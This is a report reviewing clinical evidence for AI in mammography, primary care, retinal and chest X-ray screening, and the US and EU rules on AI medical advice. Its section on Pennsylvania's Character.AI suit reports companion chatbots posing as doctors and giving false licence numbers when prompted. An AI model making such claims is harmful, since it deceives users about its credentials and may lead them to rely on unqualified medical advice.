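In Fenton's study, specificity fell by a statistically significant amount and biopsies rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity also rose, but that could have been chance. According to the US National Cancer Institute, the researchers estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 were recalled unnecessarily and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

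Fenton's results covered an average of only 18 months of use, so the radiologists may still have been learning. Lehman and colleagues tested this by leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and their results did not change. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, though this was a subgroup result and the researchers advise caution. By then, CAD was in use for most American screening mammograms and cost over $400 million a year.

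Prevalence explains much of the gap between the reader studies and practice. In the 2003 study, one woman in four had cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that in ordinary screening, even on an optimistic estimate, CAD would help radiologists find only one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who learn to ignore the marks will ignore some of the correct ones too. Radiologists in an earlier reader study also showed evidence of automation bias, as they were less likely to report a visible lesion if CAD had not marked it.

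Some of the evidence was positive. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes research by Gromet in which CAD helped radiologists working alone find more cancers, with only a small increase in recalls. In England, where two people read each mammogram, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports a randomised trial of whether CAD could replace the second reader. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers, compared with 87.7% for two readers, but the recall rate was higher, at 3.9% rather than 3.4%. CAD therefore did better as a substitute for a second reader than as an addition to a single one. The main trial of modern AI tested a similar substitution.

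### How the MASAI trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. After exclusions, the analysis covered 105,915 women.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure. A commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score, which then determined how many radiologists read the images:

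- **Scores 1 to 9:** one radiologist.
- **Score 10:** two radiologists.
- **The riskiest 1%, labelled 10H:** two radiologists, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the images before switching the marks on. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

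The table combines the figures from Hernström and colleagues with the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The numbers of false alarms and interval cancers are calculated from the published figures.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
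|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with almost no increase in false alarms and 44.2% fewer readings. The reduction in hours may be smaller, because a radiologist might take longer over a mammogram when they know nobody else will check it or when they have AI marks to consider.

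### Why the trial counted interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next scheduled screen, or within two years of the last one. MASAI's main outcome was the rate of these cancers, which is a better test of screening than the number of cancers found.

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Interval cancers, which become apparent between screens, tend to grow faster. Their rate should fall if AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, but if AI mainly adds harmless ones, detection will rise and the interval cancer rate will stay the same.

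MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Before it began, the researchers decided that the AI workflow would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with usual screening. The observed rate was 12% lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the workflow passed narrowly. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and an 18% increase would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

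The trial therefore shows that Swedish radiologists could do without most second readings and keep interval cancers within the margin, but not that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, also describes the 12% reduction as non-significant. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48). This is encouraging, but the numbers are small.

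The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but overdiagnosis may account for part of it. The sensitivity calculation treats interval cancers, those found between screens, as missed cases. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same total number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. Some of the 65 extra cases may be due to chance. Others may be cancers that would have surfaced at a later screen, and finding those sooner is the purpose of early detection. Some may be overdiagnosed, which would raise sensitivity because each overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correctly detected case. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, removing them would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to 76.9% (273 of 355) and eliminate about half of the gain.

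The types of cancer suggest that overdiagnosis is not the main explanation. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the place where they began. Twelve of these were high-grade, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. But both early detection and overdiagnosis produce small tumours. Later screens could help to separate the two, because cancers that AI only detects earlier should be missing from the next round. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

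### A comparison of two workflows

MASAI compared mammogram reading by one or two radiologists with AI against reading by two radiologists without it. A radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. The trial did not compare AI alone with radiologists, although it is sometimes cited as proof that AI reads mammograms better than they do.

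The AI workflow also removed most second readings, gave radiologists the risk score and showed them marks on the images. The trial can't show how much each of these changes contributed. The score may have mattered a great deal, because it showed radiologists where to concentrate their attention. Radiologists also knew which group each woman was in. To avoid choosing the group they preferred, they rolled a die before each session to decide which mammograms to read.

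Another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, came closer to testing AI against radiologists. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the same women's mammograms, and the researchers worked out which cancers each combination would have found. AuntMinnie reports that AI with one radiologist, and AI alone, were on par with two radiologists. However, before recalling anyone, radiologists discussed the mammograms that any of the three readers had flagged, so "AI alone" means that AI alone chose which women the radiologists would discuss.

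The MASAI result may not apply elsewhere. The trial sites used one AI system and one brand of mammography machine, and 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year. Screening in the United States is usually annual and relies on one reader, so there is no second reading for AI to replace.

A newer version of the software could also change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on past mammograms from Norway. The later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rules, that would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade might do little to reduce the number of interval cancers,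 which is the more important outcome.

### PRAIM and the studies that followed

The German PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but gives weaker evidence about cause and effect. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Germany, and each could choose whether to use software with AI support. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

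The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used the AI software; both radiologists had used it for 107,769 of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3). The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found cancer in 20 women whose scans the AI had labelled normal.

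Because the radiologists chose when to use AI, the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the results. For example, radiologists might have used AI more often for easy mammograms, or the keenest users might already have been better readers. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but only random assignment can account for the rest. They also had no interval cancer results, so the study can't show whether the extra detection prevented later disease.

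PRAIM is still useful alongside MASAI because it used a different AI system, machines from five manufacturers and 119 radiologists, and also found a gain. The European position paper describes another non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and radiologists' reading workload fell by 34%. Because the gain appears in several countries, with different software and ways of working, it is unlikely to be specific to southwest Sweden.

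EDITH, a much larger trial in England, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment was under way. A trial of that size could estimate the effect on interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did.

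### Language models in clinics

The largest early study of a language model in routine care took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Many of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the record as a clinician filled it in, but the clinician still made every decision. A green signal meant no concerns, yellow meant advice the clinician could ignore, and red meant a possible safety problem the clinician had to look at before continuing.

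Korom and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without the tool during 39,849 visits (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

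These are relative reductions in errors that reviewers found in written records. The tool prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, and a visit with better notes may look like better care. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study needs very many patients to detect an effect on recovery. Penda and PATH, a non-profit health organisation, planned a further randomised trial focused on patients' outcomes.

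How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. At first, clinicians left many of the red warnings unresolved. Managers then coached them and appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from 35–40% to about 20%. A clinic that installed the same software without this coaching and promotion might see much less benefit.

After earlier consultations with actors, Google's AMIE was tested in a small study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The 100 adults in the study described their problem to AMIE by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A supervisor watched every conversation and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. The patients' doctors received AMIE's findings before the appointment.

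AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated the overall quality of AMIE's diagnoses and plans about the same as the doctors', but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. This differs from the experiment with actors, in which AMIE did better than doctors on almost every measure. One likely reason is that the Boston doctors could examine their patients and knew what their own clinic could arrange.

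The final diagnosis came from the patient's record eight weeks later, and the doctor who wrote that record had seen AMIE's suggestions. AMIE could therefore have influenced the diagnosis that researchers used to judge it. The study also had no comparison group, so it shows that such conversations are feasible under supervision but not that they improve care.

In January 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial of PreA with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in China. PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and gives the specialist a summary. Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA, and patients found it easier to communicate with the specialist. Both outcomes matter to patients, but neither shows whether their health improved. The evidence for language models in care is therefore much more limited than the evidence for AI in breast screening, where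 researchers followed women for two years.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Some problems with AI appear only in use. In 2018 and 2019, Google tested its diabetic retinopathy system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses there already photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, but the results could take ten weeks. The AI could give a result while the patient waited.

Beede and colleagues (2020) observed the clinics, interviewed the nurses, and found that the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses put through it in the first six months because their quality was too low. Most clinics had no dedicated dark room, so pupils did not widen enough for a clear photograph. The system had strict quality standards to avoid mistakes, but the nurses thought some rejected images were readable. A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, which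 could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared sending them on an unnecessary journey. Slow internet connections also caused queues.

None of this would appear in a reader study, because researchers usually remove unreadable images beforehand. Rejected images also reduce the share of patients who get a correct answer, which sensitivity and specificity do not capture. A system that is right about 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 21% gives a correct answer for only 75% of patients (0.79 × 95%).

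These problems did not last. In a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, published in 2022, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy. Specialists who read the same images had a similar specificity but a lower sensitivity, 84.8%. The earlier observations from the clinics are therefore better evidence about how to introduce such a system than about how well it can work.

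### A tool that emergency doctors stopped using

An accurate tool can't help if doctors don't use it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, which uses several language models to advise emergency doctors. The study involved 1,138 patients in two units of the same emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

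Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Over the four weeks, the share of doctors using the tool fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would use it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. A doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to tiredness. That plausibly explains why use fell within a shift, but not why it also fell from week to week, since doctors are tired at the end of a shift in any week. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have concluded that the tool did not help with most patients. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they kept it for tasks where they found it worthwhile.

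Experiments with written cases can overstate how much an AI will help in routine use, because the doctors taking part have an hour and no other patients, and are asked to use the AI. If an AI improves diagnosis by ten percentage points when doctors use it, but they use it for only 30% of patients, the average gain will be at most three points, unless they choose the patients who benefit most.

A tool may do better if it fits into a step staff already have to complete. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of software that advises nurses as they assess new arrivals. Nurses using the software more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

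### Loss of skill after exposure to AI

Doctors who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy raises the share of patients found to have an adenoma. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which this share rose, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed bowel cancer.

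Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it for some patients. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

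The researchers suggest that doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. Other explanations are possible because the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Doctors might also have chosen AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further study, which seems right for a single non-randomised study.

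Even if the effect is real, hospitals could still have good reason to use AI. The drop of six percentage points without AI is smaller than the gains with it in the two trials, so patients could be better off overall if the AI were always available. The loss would matter most when the software failed, when a doctor moved to a hospital without it, or when the AI missed something and the doctor was the only safeguard. Hospitals that rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes would need to check that the doctors still can.

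### First Read and radiology reports

Newer products draft the whole radiology report for a doctor to edit. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc announced results for one of these, First Read, which was still investigational. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the figures. Independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 chest X-rays and CT scans without knowing which reports radiologists had written with First Read. The table shows how often they disagreed with a report in a way that was likely to matter clinically.

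| | Without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

In absolute terms, this is 20 fewer important disagreements per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-rays. The number of cases and the use of reviewers who did not know the source are strengths. But this is a developer's preliminary study of its own product, and its relevance depends on whether the radiologists and scans in the two groups were alike. If radiologists chose First Read for simpler scans, for example, that alone would lead to fewer disagreements.

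The reference standard was also another radiologist's opinion rather than what later happened to the patient. The results are a good reason to run an independent randomised trial, but they are much weaker evidence than MASAI, and they don't show how accurate First Read is without a radiologist.

### Systems that report without a doctor

A few systems work without a doctor checking each result. The first to gain wide attention was for diabetic retinopathy. Sánchez describes the trial behind it, in which the system examined 900 people with diabetes and had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The system met the targets agreed with the FDA, which authorised it in 2018. Its output is whether to refer the patient to a specialist, so a doctor sees only the patients with a positive result.

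In 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist. This is easier than diagnosis because the system only has to avoid clearing someone who is ill, not name the disease. Its developers can therefore set a threshold that gives very high sensitivity and accept a low specificity.

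Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on archived X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists in chest radiology judged 1,100 of them abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 that showed something critical. The original radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who may leave a minor or long-standing change out of a report because it does not affect the patient's care.

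The system correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28.0%. It also wrongly cleared ten abnormal X-rays, so it would have reported 130 of the 1,529 on its own, or 8.5%. About one in 13 of those reports would have been wrong, although nearly all the errors were minor. The system would save less than 8.5% of reading time, because normal X-rays are usually the quickest to read. The saving would be larger where fewer patients are ill. At the same accuracy, a clinic where 80% of X-rays were normal could leave about 23% of all its X-rays to the system.

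In 2024, Plesner's group tested another AI product on X-rays from 1,961 patients. At a sensitivity of 99.0%, it could clear 47.1% of the normal ones. With suitable thresholds, it missed critical findings no more often than the radiologists' reports did, but its mistakes were on average more serious for the patient. The researchers thought this was probably because the radiologists knew why each patient had come for an X-ray, and the AI didn't have that information.

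Both Danish studies were retrospective, so no patient went without a radiologist's report because of the AI. They show that the systems could probably clear some X-rays as safely as radiologists do, but they can't show what would happen if nobody checked those images afterward. For instance, a doctor who receives an automatic "normal" report might stop investigating a persistent cough. A prospective trial would need to follow the patients whose X-rays the AI had cleared and count the diseases found later, much as MASAI counted interval cancers.

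Breast screening could move in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that AI rated high-risk, they would have read about 70% fewer, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. That loss could be acceptable if radiologists spent the time saved on the women at highest risk, or if AI found enough other cancers to make up for it. MASAI can't settle the question, because a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring mammograms.

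## What law, regulators and companies mean by medical advice

ChestLink has one narrow task, and its European certificate covers only that. People can ask a chatbot anything, and whether its answer counts as medical advice depends on whose definition applies. The table gives six kinds of reply to someone who types, "I have had chest pain since this morning, what should I do?"

| Kind of reply | Example |
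|---|---|
| General facts | Chest pain can come from the heart, lungs, stomach or muscles. |
| Possible causes | Pain that has lasted since this morning could be a heart attack, a clot in the lung, acid reflux or a strained muscle. |
| Urgency level | This could be an emergency. Call an ambulance now. |
| Named diagnosis | You are probably having a heart attack. |
| Treatment recommendation | Chew an aspirin while you wait, unless you are allergic to it. |
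| Prescription | A prescription for nitroglycerin is on its way to your pharmacy. |

First-aid guidance generally treats new, unexplained chest pain as a possible emergency, so this person most needs to know how urgently to seek care. A reply that tells them this is also one of the hardest to classify as medical advice or not.

### State definitions of practising medicine

US states license the practice of medicine, and their laws usually define that practice rather than "medical advice". New York's Education Law defines it as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human "disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition". An unlicensed person who told a stranger he was having a heart attack, or wrote him a prescription, would be practicing medicine under this definition. Recommending aspirin would probably count too, but stating general facts about chest pain would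 not.

The possible causes and the urgency level are less clear. A medical encyclopedia lists the causes of chest pain, and a first-aid poster tells people to call an ambulance, yet neither publisher needs a licence. A doctor who gave the same answers after hearing this person's symptoms would be doing medical work, because the doctor would have considered one person's case rather than addressed everyone.

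Texas law counts diagnosing or treating someone as practising medicine only if the person doing it "publicly professes to be a physician or surgeon" or charges for the service, directly or indirectly. Under that wording, a free chatbot that presents itself as software could name a diagnosis without practising medicine, while the same answer from a paid service might count as practising medicine.

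Legislators wrote these definitions with people in mind. It is unsettled whether a company practises medicine when its software tells a user what is wrong with them.

### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania has an easier argument in its lawsuit against Character.AI, a site where users talk to AI characters. The state sued in May 2026, after a task force had spent several months looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. A key part of the case is that a chatbot gave a false medical licence number, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026), an investigation by the news organisation Spotlight PA.

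White's investigation covered ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted. On some sites, the reporter first had to write a description to create a doctor character. The test therefore shows that these sites allow such claims, but it does not measure how often ordinary users come across them.

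Since 2024, Character.AI has told users through displayed notices that its characters are not real people and that users should not rely on characters such as doctors for professional advice. The dispute is partly about whether a general notice offsets a specific false claim that a character makes later in the conversation. A licence number is harder to dismiss as role play than a white coat in a profile picture, because it refers to a real public register.

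Other states have passed laws against such claims. Oregon prohibits chatbots from using the title "nurse" or anything similar, according to *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025), an article by the law firm Cooley. California prohibits an AI system's advertising and functions from implying that its advice comes from a licensed person, and treats each prohibited term as a separate violation, according to an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026).

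Rules of this kind cover how the chatbot presents itself, and the content of its reply hardly matters. Even the general facts about chest pain could be a violation if the chatbot introduced itself as a licensed cardiologist, but without such a claim it could name a diagnosis and not break these particular rules.

Some states go further for mental health. Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed professionals but lets them use AI for administrative and supplementary tasks, subject to consent requirements (Mondaq, *Illinois becomes the first state to regulate the use of AI*).

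### When the FDA treats software as a medical device

States regulate who may practise medicine, while the FDA regulates products. Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. The FDA judges intent from evidence such as labelling, advertising and design. Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 to exclude some software that supports doctors' decisions.

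The current interpretation of that exclusion is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. It replaced a version from 6 January and made a minor correction about time-critical decisions. The guidance is not legally binding, although the statute behind it is. To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) trace.
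- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that advises the person with chest pain fails the third condition, because that person is a patient. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

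That does not mean the FDA will act against it. A separate FDA policy on mobile apps places medical reference works and general patient education outside the device rules, and the general facts fall into this category. The policy also lists software that the agency does not intend to regulate for now, including symptom checklists that produce possible conditions and questionnaires that suggest what kind of facility to visit. These are close to the possible causes and the urgency level, but the policy describes fixed checklists, and it is less clear how far it covers an open-ended conversation. Neither part of the policy covers a product intended to diagnose a heart attack or choose its treatment.

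The rules are looser when the user is a doctor. The 2026 guidance lets software give a doctor a single diagnosis or treatment if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The FDA still considers such software a device but does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. This leniency does not extend to possible emergencies. It can cover software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The FDA also treats software as a device if it uses ECG reports and blood results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack.

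The agency's reason is that automation bias gets worse in an emergency, when a doctor has little time to check the reasoning behind a recommendation. Software designed to tell a doctor what is causing a patient's sudden chest pain would therefore probably count as a device, even though the doctor makes the final decision.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, is a separate policy for low-risk products with purposes such as fitness, sleep and stress management. Software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. If the software links healthy habits to a chronic disease, the FDA instead chooses not to enforce its device rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

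Under the wellness policy, when a reading is outside the usual range, a fitness watch can notify its wearer that seeing a professional could help. The notice cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A reply that names a heart attack or tells the user to call an ambulance goes well beyond what the policy allows, so a company could not rely on it to offer a chest pain service.

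Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said both January revisions were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued them without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, too, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation establish that purpose. General-purpose software does not become a device merely because someone uses it in a healthcare setting, and lifestyle software is not a device either.

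Suppose one company offers a language model as a general assistant and another offers the same model as a chest pain checker. Both products tell a user that a heart attack is likely. The chest pain checker is a medical device, while the general assistant may not be. Because a wrong answer could lead to death, the chest pain checker could also fall into the highest risk class, which requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

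EU law also considers whether software works on an individual's data. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that checked a patient's details for drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device, even though it did not act on the body. A searchable library of the same drug information would not normally be one. Suggesting possible causes of one person's chest pain differs from giving general facts about chest pain in a similar way.

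The intended-purpose test lets a developer know in advance which rules apply, but it also gives the developer a lot of control over which ones do. A company can say that its product does not diagnose while knowing that many users want a diagnosis. But advertising counts as evidence of purpose, so a company that advertised its assistant as a way to find out whether chest pain is serious could not easily escape the rules with a line in its terms of use.

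### What companies allow

OpenAI's rules have become less restrictive about content since 2023. The 2023 policy prohibited using the company's models to tell someone that they had or did not have a health condition, or to triage life-threatening problems, so it would have ruled out both the named diagnosis and the urgency level.

In October 2025, OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. ChatGPT continued to answer health questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported, although many users thought the ban meant it would stop. OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed.

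The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and is clearer about who has to comply. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A company that used OpenAI's models to sell a chest pain adviser would be offering a tool to others, but a person who asks ChatGPT about their own chest pain is not.

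Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, which is the conduct Pennsylvania objects to. They may not automate high-stakes medical actions without human review, which would rule out a prescription that no person had checked. But the policy does not specify which advice requires a licence, so a developer must look to state law, where New York and Texas use different tests.

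These rules govern OpenAI's customers and do not describe what ChatGPT itself will answer. In January 2026, the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI said it was designed to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Diagnosis and treatment are two of the purposes that make software a device under US law. The product's stated purpose therefore excludes medical advice, but access to a user's records makes its answers more personal. For example, a reply about chest pain could take account of an earlier heart attack.

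Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, set extra requirements, including review by a qualified professional, for some products that give medical guidance. It exempted wellness advice on subjects such as sleep and exercise.

Companies can also attach a disclaimer to each answer, but the practice has become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave several generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025 for the images. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer acknowledged in some way that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor was not enough, so an answer that said only "call an ambulance now" would have counted as having no disclaimer.

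The decline doesn't show that answers became more dangerous, since a clear instruction to get help may protect a user better than a standard warning. A disclaimer affects how authoritative the AI appears and may help a company defend itself in court, but it doesn't make a diagnosis less specific or personal.

### The proposal to license AI as a provider

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to accept that some AI practises medicine and to license it. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), its model bill for state legislators to adapt, would give the licence to the company that runs the AI.

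Whether a company needs a licence depends on what the AI does and how serious the patient's condition is. "Informational" AI, which does not suggest a specific clinical action, never needs one. "Advisory" AI offers options, possible diagnoses or treatment suggestions based on a patient's data. It needs no licence for preventive care or for chronic or non-critical conditions, even if it advises the patient directly. For critical or time-sensitive conditions, it needs a licence if people reasonably rely on it in place of professional judgement. AI that diagnoses, triages, treats or prescribes without human supervision of each case always needs a licence.

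The bill classifies a condition by the information available at the time, not by the final diagnosis. Chest pain that began this morning would probably count as time-sensitive even if it turned out to be acid reflux. A person alone at home has no professional's judgement to compare with the AI's, so a service that listed possible causes, assessed urgency, named a diagnosis or recommended aspirin would probably need a licence. With the right licence, it could also prescribe nitroglycerin, but not controlled substances such as opioids.

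A new company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. To get a full licence, its AI would have to perform at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. Comparisons of AI with doctors would then have legal consequences, and the choice of doctors would matter as much as it does in a reader study.

Supporters of the bill argue that people already use consumer apps with little oversight. In its summary, the Cicero Institute points out that licensed companies would have to carry malpractice insurance, which would give patients a way to seek compensation. The institute also expects AI to relieve shortages of doctors, especially in rural areas.

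Critics object to how the bill divides power and responsibility. If the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, or 120 if it needed a fuller ethics review, the company would automatically receive a temporary licence after swearing that it met the requirements. New rules restricting what licensed AI may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board. The bill would also cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence.

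Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, argues that these terms serve AI companies' economic interests, although the bill says oversight should not protect the economic interests of traditional health professions. Bihorac notes that a state can question and discipline a doctor who makes a bad decision, but under the bill it could only penalise a company. Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, fear that AI would take over work now done by licensed clinicians.

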